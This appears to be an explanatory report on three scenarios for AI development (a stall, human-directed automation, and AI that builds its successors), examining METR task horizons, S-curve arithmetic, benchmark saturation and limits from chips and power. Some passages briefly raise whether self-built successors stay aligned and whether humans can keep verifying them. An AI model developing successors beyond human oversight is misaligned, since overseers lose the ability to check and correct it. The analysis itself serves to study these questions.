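# Three scenarios for AI development: a stall, automation directed by people, and AI that builds its successors

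## What are the three scenarios?

AI companies now use their own AI systems to do part of the work of developing the next ones. Nobody knows how much of this work AI could take over, or how fast AI would improve if it did all of it. *When AI builds itself*, a widely read Anthropic essay that Marina Favaro and Jack Clark published on 4 June 2026, tries to lay out the possibilities. Anthropic, which develops the Claude family of AI models, is an American company that former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021. Clark is one of its founders.

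Favaro and Clark describe three futures. In the stall scenario, the growth of AI capability flattens while existing systems spread through the economy. In the directed-automation scenario, AI does most of the work of AI development, while people still set research directions and judge results. In the self-building scenario, AI systems design and develop their own successors, an ability Favaro and Clark call recursive self-improvement, and people mainly oversee and verify.

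### How companies make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. To build one, researchers first decide which weakness of the last model to fix or which new method to try. They then run experiments, often by training much smaller models with and without the proposed change, because a mistake at small scale wastes little computing power. Engineers write the software that feeds data to thousands of chips and keeps the chips working together. They then watch the main training run for crashes and odd behaviour. Researchers test what the model can do, where it fails and whether it behaves safely, and they use the results to decide what to work on next.

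Favaro and Clark sort these steps into engineering and research. For their scenarios, though, the distinction between carrying out a task and choosing it matters more, and it applies to both categories. They illustrate it with an employee's career. A beginner fixes a broken export button because someone asked. A more experienced engineer receives a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and works out the method alone. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. By Anthropic's own account, Claude in mid-2026 could work out the method for a loosely described problem but still fell well short of people in choosing goals. People in the field call this ability research taste, meaning judgement about which problems matter, which experiments to run and which results to trust.

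Applied step by step, their descriptions divide the work roughly like this:

| Step | Stall scenario | Directed-automation scenario | Self-building scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of direction | People | People | AI |
| Experiments | People and AI, much as now | Mostly AI | AI |
| Engineering | People and AI, much as now | Mostly AI | AI |
| Training run | People and AI, much as now | Mostly AI | AI |
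| Evaluation | People and AI, much as now | AI runs tests, people judge results | AI runs tests, people verify |

The AI that takes over such steps works as an agent, a system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing code, running it and correcting the errors. Agents need compute, the computing power that developers use to train models, run them and carry out experiments. Better methods raise algorithmic efficiency, which means developers need less compute to reach a given level of capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, on its basic measure of prediction error by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

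AI capability has no natural unit, so researchers use indirect measures. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's task horizon. This is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by the time a skilled person would need. On software tasks, the horizon was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. Cunningham and colleagues use the ECI for their calculations and warn that both measures have flaws.

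### What drives each scenario, and what limits it

In the stall scenario, the exponential curves in Favaro and Clark's essay turn out to be S-curves, which look exponential at first and then level off near a ceiling. The ceiling might lie in the models. More compute and data may not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, and progress would then depend on a new idea, perhaps a replacement for the Transformer, the architecture that all current frontier models share. Or the ceiling might lie in the supply chain, if chip factories, power grids or the connections between chips cannot grow fast enough. A sudden loss of chips or electricity could also slow progress, and Favaro and Clark allow for a barrier that nobody has foreseen.

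People in AI laboratories would then keep roughly their current role, but a good deal would still change elsewhere. Favaro and Clark give the example of Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities within weeks. As a result, patching vulnerabilities replaced finding them as the slow part of the defenders' job. Favaro and Clark add that today's models increasingly let a company of 100 people do the work of 1,000.

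Under directed automation, AI capability keeps rising because each better model makes its developers more efficient at producing the next. People choose the directions and judge the results. With AI help, they also build the systems that check whether AI output can be trusted. Their pace becomes the limit because the parts of a process that have not sped up cap the speed of the whole, a rule known in computing as Amdahl's law. At Anthropic, human review of code has already become a bottleneck as Claude produced more of it. Favaro and Clark nonetheless imagine 100 people doing the work of 10,000, or even 100,000.

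One objection is that automating everything else gains little if the field advances mainly through the choice of research direction. Favaro and Clark reply that paradigm-shifting ideas such as the Transformer arrive years apart, and that developers spend the time between them scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Claude is already good at that kind of work, so even if it never acquires taste, each researcher can steer far more of it than before. This reply is fair for the next few years but weaker over a longer period, because incremental gains within one paradigm can run out, and new ideas, which are scarce, then matter a great deal.

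The self-building scenario requires AI to acquire the taste as well. Favaro and Clark suspect that models may eventually pick it up, as they did the ability to explain why a joke is funny. The two describe the present signs of it as narrow. An AI system with taste would pick the problems, run the experiments and train a successor, which would then do the same. The pace of development would depend on compute and how quickly the systems found more efficient algorithms, and no longer on human working hours.

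People would mostly oversee, validate and verify the output of what Favaro and Clark call a "virtual lab". One of their greatest uncertainties is whether each new model would remain aligned, meaning that its aims and behaviour match what its developers intend. They also doubt that a very fast laboratory would speed up daily life to the same degree. Learning what a drug does over decades of use would still take decades, and constitutions fix the dates of elections.

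### Anthropic's ranking and Anthropic's interests

The essay ranks the scenarios by likelihood but gives no probabilities. Favaro and Clark include the stall "for completeness" and do not think it likely, since every capability Anthropic can measure has so far followed the same curve without bending. They think the evidence points to automation directed by people. They call AI that builds its successors plausible, but say it has not arrived and is not inevitable.

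Clark had given a bolder forecast a month earlier. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that he saw at least a 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. This forecast is consistent with the essay if directed automation is a stage on the way to AI that builds its successors, but probably not otherwise.

The case against a stall is weaker than the confident ranking suggests. An S-curve looks much like an exponential until it bends, so the lack of a bend so far is little evidence of when one might come. Favaro and Clark also base their judgment partly on Anthropic's internal data, and Anthropic has a lot of money at stake in whether progress stalls.

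Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft registration for a public share offering. The essay appeared three days later. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reported that some observers wondered whether the essay was also meant to stir up excitement before the sale. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had earlier accused Anthropic of using talk of safety to bring in regulation that would slow its rivals, an accusation Anthropic rejects. *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (WGCU, 2026) reported that the shares began trading on 19 November, after a sale that raised more than $107 billion and valued the company at around $1.5 trillion.

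Anthropic's prospectus, the document that describes a company to investors, links new models to growth in customers' usage and therefore revenue, according to *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026). A long stall would be bad for the business. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter writer thezvi went further after a close reading and took "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, to be the core of the business plan. The prospectus also lists recursive self-improvement among the risks to investors. *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* (CBS News, 2026) quotes its warning that models could pass flaws on to later models in ways "difficult to detect or remediate".

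A financial interest makes outside checks on the ranking valuable, though it does not make the ranking wrong. The most thorough check so far is METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic, published in November 2026, shortly before the shares began trading. However, Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned the assessment and redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it might help competitors.

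### How fast, and under whose direction

The scenarios differ both in how fast capability grows and in who directs the work, so they don't form a single scale from slow to fast. Cunningham and colleagues keep these questions separate in their economic models. Even if AI can do all of the research, progress may not accelerate, because ideas may become harder to find or some other input may run short. Regulation or slow adoption could also keep people doing research after AI can do it equally well at the same cost.

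Four imaginary laboratories show how the answers combine. In the first, people direct the work and capability barely grows. The researchers still argue over which experiment to run, the new model scores a point or two above the old one, and the company's extra revenue comes from hospitals and insurers buying their first AI system.

In the second scenario, AI becomes more capable while people stay in charge. Forty researchers arrive each morning to the results of several thousand overnight experiments. They drop most of the experiments, follow up on a few, and release a clearly better model every couple of months.

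A laboratory that lets its AI choose the direction of research might still progress slowly, if each improvement takes more experiments than the one before and the next data centre takes three years to build. The AI designs a successor that is only slightly better, and the yearly gain is about what human researchers used to achieve. If improvements take little work instead, a successor is ready within weeks, and the people responsible for verification are still examining one model after its successor has surpassed it.

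The scenarios can also follow one another. Directed automation could use up the gains possible with current methods and end in a stall, with agents still doing most of the work. A stall could end when somebody finds a better architecture. A single company might even be in two scenarios at once. It could let AI choose its own direction in making code run faster, because timing the code shows whether a change worked, but keep people in charge of safety research, which has no such simple test.

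### From Good's ultraintelligent machine to 2026

The mathematician Irving John Good, who had worked alongside Alan Turing, gave the idea of machines that design better machines its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design machines better than itself. An "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make.

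He infers how fast designs will improve from who does the designing, and Cunningham and colleagues object to that inference. A better designer may face a harder design problem. If each round of improvement makes the next one sufficiently harder, growth slows down instead of exploding.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of advanced AI, popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in works of 2001 and 2008 and may have coined it. He imagined a "seed AI", a program that improves itself and so gets better at improving itself. In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a blog post of December 2008, he argued that a process good at developing other processes should, once turned on itself, either flatline or "FOOM", his word for a sudden runaway. He thought progress at anything like a human pace was wildly improbable. If he was right, a laboratory whose AI builds its successors slowly is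 very unlikely. He debated the likelihood of a runaway with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog *Overcoming Bias* late that year, and Dai and Crowley summarise the exchange in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys the known kinds of self-improving software and analyses how the limits of computation restrict them.

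By 2026 the phrase had spread from theory to company documents and newspapers, and writers were using it to mean different things. Favaro and Clark use it only for an AI system that fully autonomously designs and develops its own successor. Axios applied it to AI that merely helps speed up AI research, which Anthropic says it already sees. Cunningham and colleagues also record a usage so broad that it would cover almost any technology that has ever helped improve itself. They prefer to write about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that keeps speeding up even if outside inputs such as human labour and compute stop growing. Salvaggio asks what the "self" in the phrase refers to, because a loop of improvement needs some signal to stand in for human judgement, and somebody or something has to supply that signal.

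So whether "recursive self-improvement has begun" is true depends on what an author means by it. Anthropic treated speed and autonomy separately in an amended version of its prospectus, which UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* (2026) describes based on a TechCrunch report. The company wrote that it might soon reach its internal threshold for "sharply accelerated AI-driven progress", but that it did not currently expect to be able to use Claude safely to design and create new frontier models without meaningful human oversight or understanding of the process.

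## Is AI progress slowing, and could today's methods stop yielding?

Anthropic's curves show no bend, but this is weak evidence against a stall if bends appear late, as the arithmetic of S-curves suggests they do.

### The arithmetic of an S-curve

The standard S-curve is the logistic function:

y = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t0)))

Here y is the level of capability at time t, K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate, and t0 is the moment when y reaches half the ceiling. Long before t0, the exponential term in the denominator is so large that the 1 hardly matters, and the formula reduces to exponential growth, y ≈ K·exp(−r·t0)·exp(rt). The ceiling appears only in the constant K·exp(−r·t0), where a later t0 can offset a higher K. With a doubling time of four months, raising the ceiling tenfold and making the midpoint 13 months later gives the same early curve. Early data can therefore fix the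 growth rate quite well while leaving the ceiling highly uncertain.

The slowdown is also gradual. At any moment the growth rate is r(1 − y/K), so the current doubling time equals the original one divided by (1 − y/K). If the doubling time starts at four months, it lengthens to only about 4.4 months at 10% of the ceiling, 5.3 months at 25%, and 8 months at 50%. Getting from 10% to 50% takes a little over a year, during which capability rises fivefold. An unbroken exponential would have risen ninefold in that time, ending only 1.8 times higher, and measurements of a single frontier model are often too imprecise to detect a difference of that size.

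### METR's task horizons

METR's task horizons are the best-known record of AI progress. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI agent, and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time people needed. The horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. It measures the difficulty of the work, not how long an agent can run unattended. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of estimates, reports that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

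In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models with a larger set of 228 tasks. The table gives some of the results and figures for two later Claude models. The error range for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Error range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
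| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical fit. The January figures predate that correction, so small differences between the rows mean little.

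The doubling time depends on the start date chosen for the trend line. It is 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. For the figure since 2023, METR gives an error range of 107 to 161 days, or about 3.5 to 5.3 months. A curve that began with a four-month doubling time and had already reached a quarter of its ceiling would still fit inside that range. The choice of tasks also matters, since METR's older task set gave a doubling time of 165 days for the period since 2023.

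The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results and estimated each task's difficulty for AI systems. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and those that take about 30. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The paper does not challenge the exponential trend and, if anything, makes the growth since early 2025 more impressive than the growth before it.

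In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) challenge METR's exponential trend. They fitted an S-curve to METR's data up to November 2025 and found a midpoint of 6 June 2025, which would mean that growth was already levelling off. The S-curve fitted the data much better than METR's exponential, though they concede that they tested it on the same data they used to fit it. METR objects that tiny changes in early data give such curves wildly different ceilings.

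Later models allow a fairer test. The best horizons in mid-2025 were a little under two hours on the task set that Ge and colleagues used, so an S-curve with its midpoint in June implies a ceiling of about three and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.6 came out eight months later, and even the bottom of its error range is five hours, so the simple S-curve was wrong.

Their second model is harder to dismiss. It treats capability as the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning, the step-by-step working that OpenAI began training into its models with o1 in 2024. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of staggered S-curves can keep growing roughly exponentially until the last one passes its midpoint, after which the product flattens. On this account, AI has advanced through a series of methods, each taking over as gains from the previous one ran out. They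 estimated the midpoint for reasoning as June 2026, and their forecast diverged from METR's exponential only in July. By then, METR's tasks were too short to determine which forecast was right.

### When a test fills up

A score out of 100 has to flatten eventually, even if models keep improving. SWE-bench asks a model to fix real bugs in open-source software. Anthropic reports that scores rose from the low single digits to nearly full marks in two years. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research from its code and data, scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly full marks fifteen months later. Both curves have flattened because models now get almost every question right. If a capability had levelled off, successive models would get stuck well below full marks, failing tasks that people can do.

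AI can get full marks on a test without mastering the job behind it. METR's *Notes* include a study in which software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the SWE-bench solutions that passed the automatic checks. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* recalls that by 2018 language models had already beaten people at a reading comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most work.

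METR ran out of hard tasks in the spring of 2026. To estimate the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, it needs tasks that the agent fails as well as tasks that it passes. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and used estimates for the rest. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the longest task takes about 30 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving few failures to limit the upper end of its estimate, so the error range extends to 66 hours. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that any value above 16 hours was unreliable.

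Fox points out in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that longer tasks are expensive to build and validate, so METR could not simply add more. For about half a year, METR's curve, the most closely watched in AI, could not have shown whether progress was slowing or speeding up.

### Readings up to November 2026

On 20 November, METR published its replacement suite, which includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving fast in public models and getting harder to measure. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially on the new suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review.

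The ECI can track progress for longer than any single test, because harder benchmarks still distinguish between models that score near the maximum on easier ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150, a rise of about 18 points a year. Todd cites an outside estimate of 161 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, which he thinks is slightly too high. If the estimate is right, scores rose about 16 points a year after GPT-5, so growth on the index was still roughly linear.

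The trend line is steeper than it was before 2024, though. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight kinds of curve by how well each predicts later results. Progress sped up on the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Two separate straight lines fit these measures best, one for models without reasoning and one for reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast. Progress did not speed up on a fourth measure, based on a machine-learning test called WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers have not trained models much for those conditions.

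Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* is less optimistic. It compares forecasts based on METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. The length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than those forecasts implied. This covers only four months at one company, and staff may assign harder work as the systems improve, which would hide some of the progress. Still, the data measure real research work, which is what the scenarios are about, while METR's original tasks were a simplified substitute for it.

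Neither METR's November results nor the ECI shows a stall, and METR's assessment of Anthropic that month found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. But the Epoch result implies that if the faster pace came with one family of methods, it could end when those methods stop yielding gains.

### Larger training runs and reinforcement learning

Larger training runs improve language models predictably, but each further gain takes more compute. Suppose ten times the compute removes a tenth of a model's remaining errors. Halving the errors would then take between six and seven tenfold increases, or nearly four million times the compute.

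Progress has stayed fast because the inputs also grow exponentially. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, estimate yearly growth factors of 1.5 from better chips, 2.5 from higher spending and 3 from better algorithms. Multiplied and rounded down, these give about tenfold growth a year in "effective compute". If spending levelled off, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year. In the example above, errors would then fall more than a third more slowly, a marked slowdown but some way from a stall.

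Ge and colleagues believe that gains from the underlying models began to level off in late 2024. Mythos Preview is evidence against this. It was ahead of the trend on tasks for coding agents, and it costs about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which Todd takes as a sign that it is about five times as large. If its size explains its performance, larger models were still bringing gains in 2026. But Anthropic could not repeat a fivefold increase in size every few months, so Todd warns against treating the result as a lasting acceleration.

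Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers, has a different weakness. When developers first applied it to reasoning, it used a small share of their compute, so they could scale it up tenfold, and perhaps tenfold again, without adding much to the total cost. Once it makes up a large part of that cost, it can grow only as fast as the total.

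*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicts on these grounds that growth will return to a seven-month doubling time in 2026 or 2027. It estimates that the fast years will by then have brought forward about two years of ordinary progress. METR's November results do not look like that slowdown, but the predicted period has another year left.

One commenter under the post thought the slowdown was already visible in the 80% horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. METR calculates it as h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If a model becomes less consistent, β falls, and its 50% horizon can jump while its 80% horizon barely moves. The commenter thought the 80% horizon had returned to its older, slower growth after o3. Todd placed Claude Opus 4.6 on or slightly below the trend for this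 measure. This faint sign may be the closest thing to a slowdown in METR's 2026 data.

### Longer thinking and its cost

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, attributes most of the recent progress to inference scaling, or letting a model work for longer on each problem. A developer pays for training once, but for inference every time somebody uses the model. Longer inference therefore stops being worthwhile when it costs more than the task is worth to the customer. Ord expects an appreciable slowdown from 2027.

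The usual reply is that the cost of a given level of capability falls very fast. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has dropped by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, or by a factor of 13 according to another estimate. If the price fell 13-fold a year, a task that costs $1,000 to run today would cost under $6 in two years. This answers the worry that useful AI will stay too expensive for most people, but it helps less at the frontier, where developers want new capabilities and have to pay for them before the price falls.

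Ord's account of the past is hard to test. Epoch AI notes that longer inference, heavier use of reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning all arrived within the same few months, so its trend lines cannot separate their effects. One way to separate them is to stop a model from writing out its reasoning and measure how much ability remains.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* describes such a test on the model OpenAI released in September 2026. The model's 50% horizon without written reasoning was probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The same researchers, using data up to April 2026, had expected models to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 by the end of the decade. Their tasks were nearly too easy for the model, so the estimate is rough. Even the estimate's low end of 8 minutes is hard to reconcile with the idea that progress now comes mostly from thinking longer.

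A test that gave agents large budgets supports Ord better. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR let six models spend up to $10,000 each on speeding up the training of a small language model. By METR's very uncertain estimate, people need about $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain in speed. The best two agents achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%, and none remained better value than people beyond a budget of $3,300. Extra spending on these agents stopped being worthwhile quite early, though all six started from code that volunteers had already optimised heavily.

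### Data, judgement and new architectures

The first stage of training relies mainly on human writing, and the stock of good text grows far more slowly than compute. A model also learns less from text it has already seen. Genewein and colleagues think developers may overcome the shortage fairly smoothly by training models on data the models generate themselves while acting in simulations or in the real world. This works best where a computer can check the results, because a model that trains on its own unchecked output may learn its own mistakes. Developers could therefore run short of checkable tasks instead of text.

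The difficulty of checking results also limits reinforcement learning outside mathematics and code. A program can confirm within seconds that code passes its tests, but it takes much longer to find out whether a new research direction was a good choice. That leaves little feedback to train on, so AI's research taste may lag behind its other skills.

METR's November update included tasks of this kind. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long been sceptical of AI benchmarks, told MIT Technology Review that the results did not surprise him. Epoch AI cautions that the acceleration it found is concentrated in programming and mathematics and may not extend to work that is harder to verify.

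But models can be behind in a field and still be improving. METR found that time horizons in other fields differed greatly in length but grew at similar exponential rates. Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on its staff's most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. Another copy of Claude judged those successes, which is a good reason to discount the figure somewhat. The new METR tasks are better evidence, but a single round can show only how far behind the models are, and a second is needed to show whether they are improving.

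Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who led AI research at Meta for years, makes the more radical argument that large language models will not reach human-level intelligence however far companies scale them. He contends that learning to predict text does not give a system the working model of the physical world that it would need to plan, and that small errors pile up over a long answer.

The argument about errors assumes that a model gets each step wrong with probability e and never recovers. Its chance of completing n steps is then (1 − e)^n, which falls to 50% after about 0.69/e steps, or 69 steps if the error rate is 1%.

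The same formula also helps explain why task horizons have grown so quickly. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.5% doubles the number of steps an agent can take with the same chance of success, a point made in 2025 by Sinha and colleagues, whom Ge and colleagues cite. The formula ignores agents' ability to notice and fix their mistakes. LeCun would be right about a ceiling if training could not reduce the error rate below a certain level, but METR's data showed no clear sign of such a limit for tasks of up to about 16 hours. This evidence has little bearing on his claim about the physical world, because nearly all of METR's tasks are software tasks.

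Even if he is right, a lack of new architectures might not stop progress soon. Genewein and colleagues, like Favaro and Clark, credit small changes more than breakthroughs, at least for past gains in algorithmic efficiency.

METR's reviewers at Anthropic had unusually good access to information about all these limits. They saw no evidence of a major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). But they said they were not confident in this conclusion and that their understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the review.

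### What a real bend would look like

The capability in the earlier example, which doubles every four months and has reached 10% of its ceiling, will be at half the ceiling after about 13 months and at 90% after about 25. An exponential from the same starting point would be 1.8 times as high at the first date and nine times as high at the second. Only the second gap clearly exceeds METR's error ranges, so a slowdown that began today might take until well into 2028 to confirm.

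One disappointing model would therefore prove little. Several successive models from more than one company falling below the trend, on tasks well within the test's range, would be more convincing. The 80% horizon and the ECI should weaken too, because a fall in one measure could come from a change in its tasks. It would also help to know which models companies had not released. METR's estimate for Anthropic was higher than the company's own published figure because METR included unreleased Anthropic models. If companies keep their best models private for longer, the public record will flatten even while the technology keeps improving.

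A slower trend would not necessarily mean a stall. With a seven-month doubling time, horizons would still grow more than threefold a year, as they did before 2024. In an S-curve, the doubling time keeps lengthening, for example to 8 months, then 16, then 32, unless a new method starts another climb. This pattern would be evidence against today's methods only if compute kept growing at its usual pace throughout. Otherwise, the cause might be a shortage of chips or power.

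## Could chips, electricity, money or a decision to slow hold AI back?

Progress could slow even if nothing is wrong with today's methods. Developers have kept AI improving rapidly partly by using far more compute each year, which takes chips, data centers, electricity and money. Companies and governments could also decide to slow development.

### From the chip factory to the power line

A handful of factories produce the processors that train frontier models. TSMC of Taiwan makes most of these processors, including those that Nvidia designs, and a new factory takes years to build and equip. Packaging then places each processor beside stacks of fast memory so that data reaches it quickly enough to keep it running. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of this memory. If memory or packaging runs short, finished processors can't be used.

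Memory was expensive in 2026. Nvidia signed multi-year deals to buy $390 billion of it, according to an analyst quoted in Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO*. International Business Times Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026) reports that Meta attributed an increase in its spending forecast to higher component prices. Part of the growth in AI spending therefore pays for higher prices rather than more compute.

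Training a large model also depends on the links between chips, because thousands of chips work on the model together and must keep exchanging results. Suppose a training step takes ten seconds, nine for calculation and one for the exchange. Eight times as many chips would cut the calculation to 1.1 seconds, but if the exchange still took a second, the whole step would be only 4.7 times faster. Faster links would bring the speedup closer to eight times. Anthropic lists slow links among the possible limits on progress but gives no figures for them.

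Transformer's October 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* works out how many chips larger models would need, with help from Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 chips for about three months. A run a hundred times larger would have needed 800,000 of the better chips then in common use, and OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025, many of them in use serving customers. Releasing a model a hundred times larger every two years would mean expanding capacity tenfold a year, which You considered unrealistic. He thought one every three years might be feasible, though even that requires nearly fivefold growth a year. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power is growing more slowly than that, by about 3.3-fold a year, at which rate a hundredfold increase takes almost four years.

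A finished data centre needs a grid connection. The grid operator must first check whether existing lines and power stations can supply it, and may have to build more. On 18 June 2026, the US energy regulator ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). In February, Anthropic had pledged to pay for all the grid upgrades its own data centres need, bring new power generation online and use less electricity at peak times. Such a pledge may win over other electricity customers, but it does not speed up permit approval.

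Anthropic's prospectus lists delays in power connections and shortages of chips and equipment as risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026). This is weak evidence of a bottleneck, because companies list almost every risk they can think of in a prospectus. Anthropic's contracts and costs are better evidence. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that either side can cancel most of Anthropic's $41.3 billion agreement with the data-centre company Lambda if Lambda fails to secure a lease on the building in time. In the third quarter of 2026, when demand exceeded Anthropic's contracted capacity, it bought $5 billion of short-term compute at much higher prices.

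Compute was scarce, but the supply was still growing fast. Oracle delivered more than 300,000 graphics processors to customers in its latest quarter, almost three times as many as in the last quarter of its previous financial year. METR's reviewers also saw no major obstacle in compute for the next 12 months. The physical supply chain limits how fast AI can grow, but nothing in the 2026 evidence suggests that it will soon stop that growth. Factories and grid connections take longer than 12 months to plan and build, so little can be inferred from this evidence about 2028 and later.

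### How much a compute slowdown would matter

If spending levelled off, computing power from chips would grow only 1.5-fold a year, the rate Genewein and colleagues attribute to better designs. Effective compute would then grow 4.5-fold a year (1.5 from chips times 3 from algorithms) instead of 9.9-fold (3.3 times 3). That is about two thirds of the former pace on a logarithmic scale (ln(4.5)/ln(9.9) = 0.66), so progress that used to take a year would take about 18 months. If growth in task horizons slowed in the same proportion, a four-month doubling time would become about six months, still shorter than the seven months METR measured for the period before 2024.

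The result depends on how fast algorithms improve, and estimates differ widely:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Effective compute, chips growing 3.3-fold | Effective compute, chips growing 1.5-fold | Remaining pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 9.9-fold | 4.5-fold | 66% |
| 3.5-fold | 11.6-fold | 5.3-fold | 68% |
| 10-fold | 33-fold | 15-fold | 77% |

Researchers disagree partly because they measure different things. The 700-fold gain that Cunningham and colleagues report for matching GPT-2 is only about 2.6-fold a year over seven years. It covers only prediction error, and only at GPT-2's level of performance, which is very low by today's standards. The researchers note that a fuller account would include what models can do with their training, and they count the rate of improvement inside AI companies among the biggest unknowns.

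All three rows are based on the assumption that algorithms would improve just as fast with fewer new chips. This may be wrong, because Gundlach and colleagues (2025), whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, found that many efficiency gains depend on scale. For example, the Transformer saves far more compute compared with older designs in a large training run than in a small one. If training runs stop growing, part of the efficiency gain disappears.

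Suppose half of the threefold yearly gain in efficiency, measured logarithmically, comes from running at a larger scale. With chips growing 1.5-fold a year, efficiency would then improve only about 2.1-fold and effective compute 3.1-fold, half the former pace. If the whole gain depended on scale, the pace would fall to a third. A severe compute slowdown could therefore leave AI advancing at a third to two thirds of its recent speed. It would advance faster than that only if efficiency improved much more than threefold a year. A shortage of chips for experiments could reduce the speed further by slowing the search for better algorithms.

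A shortage of chips may already have slowed one part of AI development. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 post by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, charts how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, the first and most general stage of training. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 was hardly better at this than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. According to Transformer, one reason was that companies lacked the chips for much larger runs. Another was that they had found cheaper ways to improve their models.

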